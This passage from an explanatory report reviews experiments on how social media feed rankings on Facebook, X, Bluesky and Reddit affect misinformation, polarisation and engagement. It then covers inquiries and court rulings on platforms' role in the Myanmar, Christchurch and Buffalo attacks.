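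In the second experiment, the researchers removed every reshared post. The results support the Facebook memos that blamed reshares for spreading misinformation, but removing reshares also left participants knowing less about the news. Andrew Guess, who led the study, explained in Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) that reshares include more posts from trustworthy sources than untrustworthy ones. GWU's IDDP's *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) notes some uncertainty about whether users in general would also lose knowledge.

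### Fewer posts from one's own side

The third experiment tested the idea of echo chambers, in which people hear only from those who agree with them. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, first measured how much content came from like-minded sources among all adult Facebook users in the United States. A typical user got about half of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 15% from those with opposing politics. For about one user in five, like-minded sources supplied more than three-quarters of the feed. Most of this content had nothing to do with politics.

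The researchers then moved posts from like-minded sources down in the feeds of randomly chosen participants. On a typical day, someone with the altered feed saw 92 posts from these sources instead of 143. Posts from opposing sources rose from 21% to 28% of views, and those from sources with no clear leaning rose more. Posts from accounts that Facebook had identified as repeatedly sharing misinformation fell from 0.76% to 0.55% of views. Participants partly counteracted the change by reacting to a larger proportion of the like-minded posts they still saw.

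None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed significantly. They included belief in false claims, extreme political views, and affective polarisation, which is the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any of them, and could detect much smaller changes in affective polarisation. They also tested for effects among particular kinds of people, such as those with extreme views, and none of the 272 comparisons was significant.

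This is strong evidence that cutting like-minded content for three months has little effect on people who already use Facebook. The researchers suggest the effect was small because politics made up only about 7% of what a typical user saw, people had other sources of news, and opinions are hard to shift during a heated election. For ethical reasons, they tested only a reduction in like-minded content, and an increase might have had a larger effect. They also could not measure how years of using Facebook had already affected people.

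Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, went further and said there was little evidence that social media causes harmful affective polarisation. Andrew Lensen, a computer scientist in New Zealand, objected in Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation* that the researchers had shown only that altering the ranking for a few months was unlikely to change attitudes. He added that the researchers had to trust Meta to supply the data faithfully.

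### The standard feed changed during the study

In 2024, a dispute began over the comparison feed in Guess and colleagues' experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Staff called these changes "break glass" measures, and Guess and colleagues had not reported them. Participants with the standard feed therefore had an unusually cautious version of it for part of the experiment.

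To estimate the effect, Bagchi and colleagues used another Meta dataset, which counted views of news links that people had shared at least 100 times. They classed news outlets as trustworthy or untrustworthy using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. After election day, the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24%. The experiment had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the standard feed than in the chronological one, which is equivalent to the 69% increase from the standard feed to the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues conclude that the emergency changes could account for a considerable part of this difference.

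Suppose the emergency changes caused the entire 24% fall, applied throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed. Without them, the standard feed would have contained about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Guess and colleagues counted all posts by accounts with two or more reports against them, while the critics counted links to poorly rated outlets. An increase in election rumours could also have hidden part of the emergency changes' effect.

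Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. The critics reply that the standard ranking changed during the experiment, so the results don't represent an ordinary month on Facebook. Leaked Facebook documents show that the company also stopped counting angry reactions in its ranking that autumn.

The critique is less of a problem for the findings on attitudes. If the emergency changes made the standard feed cleaner, they widened the gap in how much untrustworthy content the two groups saw, and the groups' opinions still did not diverge. The changes might have narrowed other differences, such as how much divisive material each group saw, but the timing and effects of most of them remain secret. In a statement from University College Dublin, Przemyslaw Grabowicz, the senior researcher on the critique, applauded Facebook for adopting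 the stricter ranking, which showed that a platform can reduce misinformation when it chooses to.

### Turning X's ranking on and off

The Meta experiments removed ranking for people who were used to a ranked feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested the effect of adding ranking in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. X lets users choose a ranked or unranked feed, so the researchers did not need the company's help.

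In July 2023, the polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. It randomly assigned each person to the chronological feed or the ranked feed, which is the default, and paid them a few dollars to stay on that feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the study and 3,759 the ranked feed. Within each group, about half kept their usual feed and half switched.

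In each cell of the table, the first figure is for people who kept their usual feed and the second is for people who switched. The change in percentage points is in brackets.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Priority given to issues that matter to Republicans | 37.8% → 42.5% (+4.7*) | 43.3% → 44.3% (+0.9) |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% → 25.2% (+5.5*) | 23.4% → 22.4% (−1.0) |
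| Held negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% → 40.9% (+7.4*) | 41.0% → 40.2% (−0.8) |
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% → 82.1% (+5.2*) | 80.5% → 78.9% (−1.6) |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% → 11.7% (+3.7*) | 9.8% → 10.0% (+0.2) |

*Statistically significant. Some changes differ slightly from the percentages shown because of rounding.

Switching on the ranking moved political opinions to the right by 4.7 to 7.4 points on these three questions, while switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. The individual estimates are imprecise, and the true effect on views of Zelensky could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 13 points. To guard against chance findings, the researchers also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one score. Switching on the ranking raised this score by 0.12 standard deviations, and switching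 it off raised it by only 0.02. About three times as many people took part in the switch-off comparison, so it would probably have detected a reversal of the same size.

Republicans and independents accounted for most of the shift, and Democrats' views barely changed. The shift was in ordinary political opinions, so it is not evidence of radicalisation. Neither change of feed affected people's party loyalty or affective polarisation.

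The lack of an effect on affective polarisation agrees with the Meta experiments but seems to conflict with Milli and colleagues' finding that posts in the ranked feed made readers feel worse about the other side. Milli and colleagues questioned readers immediately after each post, and such reactions may fade before a survey weeks later. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about parties are too settled to change much in a short time, although these feelings did change in experiments where researchers reranked X's feed with a browser extension.

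### What the ranking showed people

The researchers also used a browser extension to collect the first 100 posts that participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while liberal posts rose only from 32% to 33%. Most participants were not Republicans, and liberal posts were still almost twice as common as conservative ones in the ranked feed.

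The largest political change was in who posted. News organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed but 11.3% in the ranked feed. Political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, with similar gains on the left and right. Posts in the ranked feed had also received nearly five times as many likes on average. These changes came together, so the experiment cannot show whether participants' opinions moved because they saw more conservative posts, more activists or less news.

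### How followed accounts can outlast the ranking

Gauthier and colleagues trace the different effects of switching the ranked feed on and off to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed shows posts from accounts that users don't follow, and some users start following the ones they like. If they later return to the chronological feed, they still see posts from those accounts.

This can make an experiment understate the ranking's effect, as an invented example shows. Before a user tries the ranked feed, 10 of every 100 posts in their chronological feed come from conservative activists. The ranked feed raises this to 18, and the user follows several of the activists. When the user switches back, the chronological feed contains 16 such posts. An experiment that switches the ranking off therefore finds a difference of two posts, although the ranking's full effect was eight. The other six are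 now part of the baseline because the user still follows the activists.

The data from X fit this explanation. After the researchers switched on ranking for some people, those people became more likely to follow conservative activists, but not liberal ones. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. There was no such difference before the experiment. People who switched the ranking off kept following much the same accounts.

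In the survey after seven weeks, people who had switched the ranking on also had views close to those of long-standing users of the ranked feed. About 41% of both groups viewed Zelensky negatively, compared with 33% of people who stayed on the chronological feed. You would expect this if the long-standing users had gone through a similar shift before the study began.

Other explanations are possible. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more likely to be white, and they used X more for news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the result, but the two groups may also have differed in ways the survey missed, such as how much they liked to control what they saw. The evidence on followed accounts comes from the 2,387 people who shared their usernames, and the evidence on later feeds comes from a smaller group who ran the extension. Nobody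 in the experiment had the ranking switched on and then off again, so the study did not directly observe whether the new opinions lasted. Opinions might also persist because people rarely reconsider them, whatever accounts they follow.

Even so, the result affects how to read the Meta experiments. Their participants already used Facebook or Instagram, many of them for years, so their friends, pages and groups may have reflected earlier recommendations. A chronological feed would have kept those connections. Gauthier and colleagues note that an experiment in which people left Facebook altogether in 2018 reduced political polarisation, possibly because leaving also cut them off from the accounts they followed. But leaving Facebook changes much else about a person's day, and the Meta and X results may differ simply because Facebook had less political influence in 2020 than X did in 2023. Nyhan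 and colleagues found no sign that their results depended on how long someone had been on Facebook.

The same problem affects studies that compare posts. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that Twitter's ranking had probably influenced whom their participants followed, so the chronological feed they used as a baseline already included part of its effect. An experiment could avoid this by giving a random group of new users a chronological feed from the day they join and surveying them over several years. Twitter's holdout group came closest to this design, but Huszár and colleagues used it to measure only what people saw.

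## Experiments with feeds that researchers ranked themselves

Meta let researchers alter Facebook's ranking, and X lets its users turn ranking off. Outside researchers need their own way to control what people see if they want to test a ranking that no company offers. A browser extension can rearrange a company's feed on the user's computer, while Bluesky, an open social network, lets anyone build a feed from scratch.

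### How to replace a company's ranking

*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes the browser method. When someone opens the site, an extension intercepts the list of posts before the browser displays it and picks out the ones that need a score. A model scores them, and the browser shows the posts in their new order. The extension can also place short surveys between posts, so researchers can ask people how they feel while they scroll.

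Researchers can use this method without the company's permission, but it doesn't work in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling. It also starts from posts the company's software has already selected. Scoring posts takes time, and a slow page could itself annoy people. In the largest experiment, the researchers' server held every feed for half a second, including the unaltered ones, so that the delay was the same for everyone.

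Bluesky resembles Twitter but has a chronological feed by default. According to *PolitiSky24* (2025), its "Feed Generator" service gives people live access to recent posts and lets them make custom feeds with their own rules. *Bluesky* (2024), a study of the network, reports that 18,352 users had created 39,639 feeds by May 2024, though the average feed had only two likes. Researchers who build a feed there know exactly how it works, but they can only imitate the rankings of X or Facebook, and Bluesky's users lean left.

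### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

Piccardi and colleagues used an extension to test whether hostile political posts make people colder towards the other party. They first released the study as *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and Science published it in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

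The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer during the summer of 2024. A language model picked out the political posts in their feeds and checked each one for eight attitudes: hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for undemocratic candidates, support for partisan violence, opposition to cooperation between parties, distrust of other people, reluctance to mix with opponents, and biased readings of politically charged facts. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile, and they made up 10.6% of the average feed.

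The researchers ran two experiments, each with its own control group. After three days with no changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for a week in one experiment. In the other, it added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. The table shows the differences from the control groups, with feelings measured on 100-point scales. All the differences in feelings are statistically significant.

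| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, surveys in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth towards the other party, survey after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger, surveys in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, surveys in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The changes in warmth did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. The effects on anger and sadness had faded by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

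Someone who saw the average of 158 posts a day would have seen about 17 hostile ones. The first experiment cut that to one or two, and the second raised it to about 21. Removing about 15 hostile posts a day had an effect similar in size to adding about four, although the removal should have had a larger effect if every hostile post had the same influence. The estimates are imprecise enough to explain this, since the true effect of the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 points. The added posts were also different, because X had not chosen them for that person.

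The results are good evidence that hostile posts affect how people feel about the other party. They do not show that X's ranking favours such posts, because the experiment had no chronological feed for comparison. The headline of Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* nevertheless implies that it does. Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. A ranking based on engagement might therefore show people more hostile posts simply because it shows them more political posts.

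### Two degrees and three years

Piccardi and colleagues compare the shift of about two degrees on the feeling thermometer with the rise in partisan hostility in the United States. They calculate that showing people fewer hostile posts reversed the equivalent of three years of that rise, and showing them more added the equivalent of 3.6 years.

The comparison converts degrees into years. If 2.11 degrees equals three years, Americans have been cooling towards the other party by about 0.7 degrees a year. At that rate, the plausible range for the reduction corresponds to anything from under three months to almost six years of cooling.

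The national trend built up over decades and has lasted, whereas the researchers surveyed people the day after they had used an altered feed for a week. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that the effects might fade or might compound over time. If they faded within a fortnight, the experiment would not have reversed three years of the national trend. The comparison also doesn't show that feeds caused three years' worth of the trend, which started before ranked feeds existed.

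The participants saw more political content than most users. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts, because the extension could change little in a feed without politics. This requirement excluded about a quarter of the people they screened. The experiment also took place during the presidential campaign.

Even so, the result helps explain why the Meta experiments found no change in attitudes. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, argues that it often makes little difference which political side people hear from, but that changing how much animosity they see has a measurable effect.

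### Three rankings on Bluesky

In *Redesigning Algorithms to Intervene on Social Norm Misperceptions During a National Election* (Nature, 2026), William Brady and colleagues included the chronological comparison that the X experiment lacked. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, they randomly gave 2,000 American Bluesky users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, in imitation of X and Meta, and another was chronological. The third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of the small number of extreme users who post the most.

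The engagement feed contained more moral outrage and more political content than the chronological feed, by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), an article from the university's business school, gives a lower figure of 57.3% for political posts after the election, so the 80% may apply mainly to outrage. Nearly a quarter of all posts on Bluesky were political. If 24 of every 100 posts in a chronological feed were political, a 57.3% increase would raise that to about 38.

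People with the engagement feed also came to believe that their network was more hostile to the other party, which is different from becoming more hostile themselves. Their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. Hardly anyone in the study reacted to the divisive posts, according to Kellogg Insight, which suggests that a few very active accounts supply most of the posts and reactions. Engagement ranking then shows those posts to everyone else.

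The engagement feed also made people worse at judging what others found acceptable, but the two university accounts disagree about the direction of the error. Northwestern University reports that users underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts, while Kellogg Insight reports that they underestimated how acceptable others found them. Kellogg Insight's version fits better with Brady's explanation that toxic posts often attract criticism, which gives readers the impression that their network disapproves.

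Earlier laboratory work had predicted a change in behaviour. In *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, which covers four studies with 7,295 people on a simulated network, engagement rankings led people to overestimate how normal it was to post moral, emotional and partisan content, which made them intend to post more of it themselves. The Bluesky users did not post more of it over eight weeks, perhaps because stating an intention in a study is easier than changing a habit. The simulation also tested a "bridging" ranking, which favours posts that appeal across political divides. It reduced divisive content but led people to underestimate how common some of that content was.

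Brady's third feed reduced toxic and outraged posts compared with the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. Brady told Kellogg Insight that the feed made no decisions about content and only evened out how much each account was heard. The Northwestern release, however, lists lowering the probability of toxic posts as part of the design. If the software selected against toxic posts directly, the reduction mostly shows that the feed worked as intended.

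### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of alternative rankings, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They invited researchers to propose rankings that might reduce conflict, and a panel of academics judged the entries. The organisers then tested three of the entries and two other rankings they chose themselves on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. Each of the 9,386 participants saw either one of the five rankings on all three sites or, in the control group, the companies' own rankings.

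| Ranking | What it did | Notable results |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned | No significant change in polarisation |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage | Polarisation fell by 0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took positions associated with the other side | No significant change in polarisation; users reported worse experiences |
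| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on politics and social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | No significant change in polarisation; people spent less time on X |
| Add News | Added articles from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum, matched to the user's interests | Polarisation fell by 0.044 standard deviations; users reported worse experiences |

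Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this with Piccardi's 2.1 degrees and suggest that the findings may be replicable. But Piccardi's figure measures only warmth towards the other party. In Stray's experiment, the gap narrowed partly because people felt less warmly towards their own party, so their warmth towards the other party rose by less than 1.5 points.

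Only two of the five rankings had a significant effect on polarisation, but all five estimates pointed in the same direction, and the experiment was too small to establish which ranking worked best. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance. If the rankings had no effect, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The polarisation result passed the 5% threshold, but another experiment would make it more secure, especially one by an entirely separate team, because some of the same researchers worked on both this study and Piccardi's.

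Trust in other people also rose, by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no significant change in well-being, empathy for the other party or knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained extra news. They also found no change in support for partisan violence, which they measured by asking when it is acceptable to send threatening messages to the other party's leaders and how far violence is justified in pursuing political goals.

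More than 17,000 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for a week and completed a survey, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups, so the comparison between groups is less likely to be biased. However, the smaller sample makes small effects on attitudes harder to detect, including any effect on support for violence.

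### What companies might lose

A company's main reason to resist a calmer ranking is that people might use the product less. In Stray's results, average daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by about 19 seconds on X. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team say they cannot explain this pattern, but argue that it at least shows that companies have not already found the best possible balance between profit and social benefit.

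Users had a slightly worse experience on the platforms, with an index of it falling by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both rankings showed people posts from accounts they did not follow, which may have displaced posts they valued. The team also could not refine the rankings with users first, as a company would. This lack of refinement may explain why Stray's participants were less satisfied while Brady's enjoyed their alternative feed. Brady compared his feed with an engagement feed that his own team had built, whereas Stray's rankings were compared with ones that companies had spent years improving.

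Accounts of Piccardi's experiment differ on whether it changed engagement. The 2024 version reports no significant change in time spent on X or in the rates of likes and reposts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the version published in Science, reports that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes.

The clearest sign of a commercial reward for toxicity comes from Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. They too used a browser extension, but theirs hid toxic posts instead of reordering the feed. One of the researchers explains in ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) that they recruited 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube. For six weeks, a randomly chosen group had the extension hide text that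 software classed as rude, disrespectful or hostile. The researchers reported in a 2023 draft that such text made up 6.6% of what people saw.

People with the cleaner feeds spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements. Because these platforms earn their money from advertising, the number of advertisements seen is a closer measure of lost income than likes or comments. The participants' own posts also became less toxic, which suggests that toxicity spreads between users. Brady's participants showed no such change in behaviour, but his team changed the mix of posts in a feed, while this extension removed toxic text.

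In a separate survey experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found evidence that toxicity makes people curious and that, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, what engages users does not always benefit them.

The loss of advertising views seems to conflict with the longer visits to X in Stray's experiment. One difference is that three of Stray's five rankings replaced posts with others instead of only hiding them. A company might therefore lose less by replacing toxic posts than by removing them, although nobody has compared the two methods directly.

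If companies will not take the risk, users could choose other rankings. Members of Stray's team are building GreenEarth, open-source software for making custom feeds on Bluesky and related apps. In *What happens when social media users take back control?*, Schwarz describes Bonsai, a tool from Princeton researchers that lets people design their own feeds. Fifteen Bluesky users tried it for an average of 12 days. Such tools would reach only people who look for them, and someone who enjoys attacking the other party has little reason to pick a calmer feed.

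### Small averages and rare extremists

A platform can apply a new ranking to all its users and leave it in place. Stray and colleagues contrast this with one-off measures, such as a conversation with an opponent, which reduce polarisation by an average of 5.4 points but may not last or work on a large scale.

A small change in the average can also have a larger proportional effect at the extremes. Suppose hostility to the other party follows a bell curve, and call anyone more than two standard deviations above the average "very hostile". About 2.28% of people would be very hostile. If everyone's hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations, that share would fall to about 2.13%. Among 100 million users, there would be roughly 140,000 fewer very hostile people, a drop of 6%. This assumes that the most hostile people respond as much as everyone else, but they might not respond at all.

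The effect of a new ranking could be larger than these experiments suggest, because participants still saw ordinary feeds on their phones. Stray's team recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. For someone who did 40% of their scrolling there, applying the ranking to the phone as well would increase a change of 1.5 points to about 3.8, if the effect grew in proportion to exposure. But Piccardi's two experiments give reason to doubt that it does. People who scroll mostly on a computer and are willing to install a researcher's software for a small payment may also react differently from other users.

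Changing the ranking for everyone would also change what people post. Political parties told Facebook that they had become more negative when its formula rewarded attacks, so politicians and journalists might write more constructively if that brought them a larger audience. But people could also learn to imitate whatever the new software counts as constructive, which would make its score another unreliable proxy.

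None of these experiments measured whether anyone joined, or moved towards, an extremist group. The closest measures are questions about violence in Stray's surveys and in Piccardi and colleagues' published data (2025), but approving of violence in a survey is very different from taking part in it. Recruitment is also too rare for samples of this size to detect an effect. If one user in 10,000 joined a violent group over six months, even Stray's 9,386 participants would be expected to include only about one such person, too few to show whether the feed's ranking had made a difference.

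## Violent attacks, official inquiries and court rulings

Violent attacks are too rare for experiments on feeds to detect, so investigators have started from past attacks and traced what led to them. Each case raises three questions: whether ranking contributed to the attack, whether the company could have foreseen that kind of harm, and whether the law makes it liable. These questions need separate answers because a company can foresee a harm that its ranking did not cause, or contribute to one without owing anyone damages.

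### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. Hateful posts about the Rohingya had circulated on Facebook for years beforehand.

A fact-finding mission on Myanmar set up by the UN Human Rights Council reported in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. The mission called the company's response slow and ineffective, partly because its own staff had reported a post attacking a human rights defender for supposedly helping them, and Facebook had replied four times that the post did not break its rules. The mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, had told reporters in March 2018 that social media played a "determining role". The mission was more cautious in its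 written report, where it called for an independent investigation of how far posts had led to violence and regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on hate speech in Myanmar.

Facebook commissioned its own assessment from BSR, a corporate responsibility consultancy. *Human Rights Impact Assessment: Facebook in Myanmar* (2018) concluded that people had used the platform to spread hate and incite violence, and that the company had not done enough to prevent this before 2018. Facebook agreed. BSR's recommendations dealt mainly with governance, transparency and the enforcement of content rules.

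Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) reached the strongest conclusions. Drawing on interviews with Rohingya refugees and the files Frances Haugen leaked, it concluded that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya, that Meta had substantially contributed to the abuses, and that Meta owed the victims a remedy.

These conclusions cover three failings: Facebook hosted the posts, left many of them up, and may have given them a larger audience through its ranking. The evidence for the first two is direct. For example, Reuters found in 2018 that only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook in early 2015 could speak Burmese. A chronological feed would have carried the same posts and had the same two Burmese-speaking reviewers.

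There is less evidence on promotion. Amnesty cites an internal document from 2020 about a video of Wirathu, a monk known for anti-Rohingya speeches. More than 70% of the video's views came from Facebook suggesting it to people who had been watching something else. This figure measures promotion, but it covers one video and dates from three years after the expulsions. The "meaningful social interactions" formula, which gave heavy weight to comments and reshares, cannot explain the events of 2017 either, because Facebook introduced it in January 2018. The earlier feed also ranked posts by predicted engagement, so Amnesty's conclusion is plausible. To test it, researchers would need Facebook's records of how people came to see particular posts in 2016 and 2017.

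### Christchurch

On 15 March 2019 an Australian man shot dead 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack live on Facebook. A royal commission interviewed him in prison and published its report in 2020. He said he had rarely commented on extreme right-wing sites, and that YouTube had been a far more significant source of information and inspiration. The commissioners found this consistent with the other evidence of his internet use.

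The commission described two theories about YouTube's role but did not decide which applied to him. One was that recommendations lead viewers to more and more extreme videos, and the other was that YouTube made it easy for like-minded people to publish videos and find an audience. Many people still took the finding as proof that the recommendations had radicalised him. Someone can use YouTube heavily without being led by its ranking, for example by searching for videos or following links to them from message boards.

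He had also held racist views from a young age and told the commission that he had used the message board 4chan since he was 14. Most of his viewing took place before YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019, and outside researchers have almost no record of what YouTube recommended before that change.

### Buffalo

On 14 May 2022 Payton Gendron, who was 18, drove more than 200 miles to a supermarket in a mostly Black neighbourhood of Buffalo, New York, where he killed ten Black people and wounded three others. He had planned the attack for months, according to *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a ruling by the Appellate Division, Fourth Department, in the lawsuits that followed. Gendron believed in the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory that non-white people are deliberately replacing white populations. He pleaded guilty to state charges and is serving a life sentence. At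 a 2023 hearing, he said that he had believed things he read on the internet and had "acted out of hate" (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, Associated Press).

New York's attorney general investigated in 2022 and concluded that 4chan had been central to the attacker's radicalisation. 4chan shows everyone the same threads, and a thread usually moves to the top of its board when somebody replies. The families suing over the attack accepted that 4chan, Discord, Twitch and Snap did not use content-recommendation algorithms. They alleged that other companies whose platforms he used, including Meta and YouTube's owner, Alphabet, did use such algorithms and had repeatedly shown him racist and violent material.

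### What one life history can show

A detailed browsing history can show the order of events. If a man's logs show that he first opened a racist video because YouTube suggested it, and that he had never searched for anything similar, then the recommendation introduced him to it. A history can also rule out direct radicalisation by a site he never visited.

An inquiry into an attacker's viewing history cannot show what he would have done under another ranking. Suppose that two out of a million people who receive extremist recommendations later commit an attack, compared with one out of a similar million who do not. If the recommendations caused the difference, one of the two attackers would have attacked anyway. An inquiry into either man would find the same recommendations in his history and could not determine whether he was the one who would have attacked anyway. It would also not examine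 the other 999,998 people, who saw the same things and attacked nobody. Studies of average effects on YouTube viewers cannot answer the question either, because attackers are so rare.

An attacker's own explanation may also be unreliable. He may want to shift the blame, recruit others or mislead investigators, and even if he is honest, he may not know why he came to believe what he did.

### The families' claim and Section 230

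Survivors and relatives of the victims brought four lawsuits. They conceded two legal obstacles. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects racist speech of the kind Gendron read, and Section 230, part of a 1996 law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else provided.

The families therefore sued the companies as makers of a defective product. They alleged that the companies had built their platforms to keep young people hooked, that this had isolated Gendron and left him open to radicalisation, and that the companies had failed to warn anyone. A trial judge let the claims go ahead in March 2024. In July 2025 the Appellate Division reversed that decision by three votes to two.

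The majority followed two federal appeals courts. In *Force v Facebook* (2019), which concerned attacks by Hamas, the court held that matching content to a user's interests is still publishing. In *M.P. v Meta* (2025), which arose from the murder of nine Black people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, the court compared Facebook's ranking to an editor's choice of what goes on the front page.

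The families relied on *Anderson v TikTok* (2024), a case about a girl who died attempting a "Blackout Challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. In that case, another federal appeals court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not cover. The New York majority objected that, on this view, a platform would be liable for every libel its software ranked. Citing the US Supreme Court's discussion of content moderation in *Moody v NetChoice* (2024), it added that if recommendations are the company's own speech, the First Amendment protects them. The majority itself called this result "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose", because the companies would win whether or not the recommendations were their own speech.

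The First Amendment part of that argument is weaker. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court said it was not considering feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online", which comes close to describing a feed ranked by predicted engagement. The New York majority thought this reservation did not apply because the families had alleged that the companies chose material to maximise Gendron's engagement. But software that picks whatever a user is most likely to react to is responding to how users act. The majority could have argued more convincingly that real feeds also apply rules about content, as YouTube does when it demotes borderline videos.

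The two dissenting judges read the complaints differently, pointing to notifications sent through the night, videos that play automatically, endless feeds and weak age checks. A company could fix most of these without reviewing any posts. The dissenters compared them to a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. In *Lemmon v Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court had allowed a claim over that filter because Snap had designed it and the harm did not depend on what anyone posted. The dissenters also quoted Gendron: "I'm a literal addict to my phone".

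The majority replied that nobody could plausibly claim the attacker would have murdered Black people if he had been addicted to cooking tutorials or cat videos. The central difficulty in the families' case is that a claim based on the racist content faces a Section 230 defence, while a claim based only on compulsive use avoids that defence but does not explain why he chose these victims, or why he killed anyone.

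### The ruling of November 2026

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, upheld the dismissal by four votes to three on 23 November 2026, but for a different reason. The majority held that even if everything in the complaints was true, the attack was not a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of how Meta, Alphabet and Reddit had designed their platforms. It found Gendron's actions so extraordinary that they broke the chain of causation as a matter of law, and did not rely on Section 230 for these three companies. The claims against Amazon, Discord, Twitch and 4chan failed because the complaints did not specify what made those services addictive.

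Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, describes the 4–3 vote as closer to 3–1–3. The unsigned majority opinion is six paragraphs long. Judge Caitlin Halligan supplied the fourth vote, rejecting the link to the murders, but she agreed with the three dissenters that the families had properly alleged that the companies "tortiously designed addictive products". Four of the seven judges therefore accepted that part of the claim.

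Halligan rejected it for several reasons. Gendron had researched and planned the attack at length. She knew of no court that had held provocative content to be the legal cause of a violent crime. If a correlation between using social media and one user's crime were enough, companies could be liable for a vast range of acts. The families also acknowledged that racist content was a necessary part of the causal chain.

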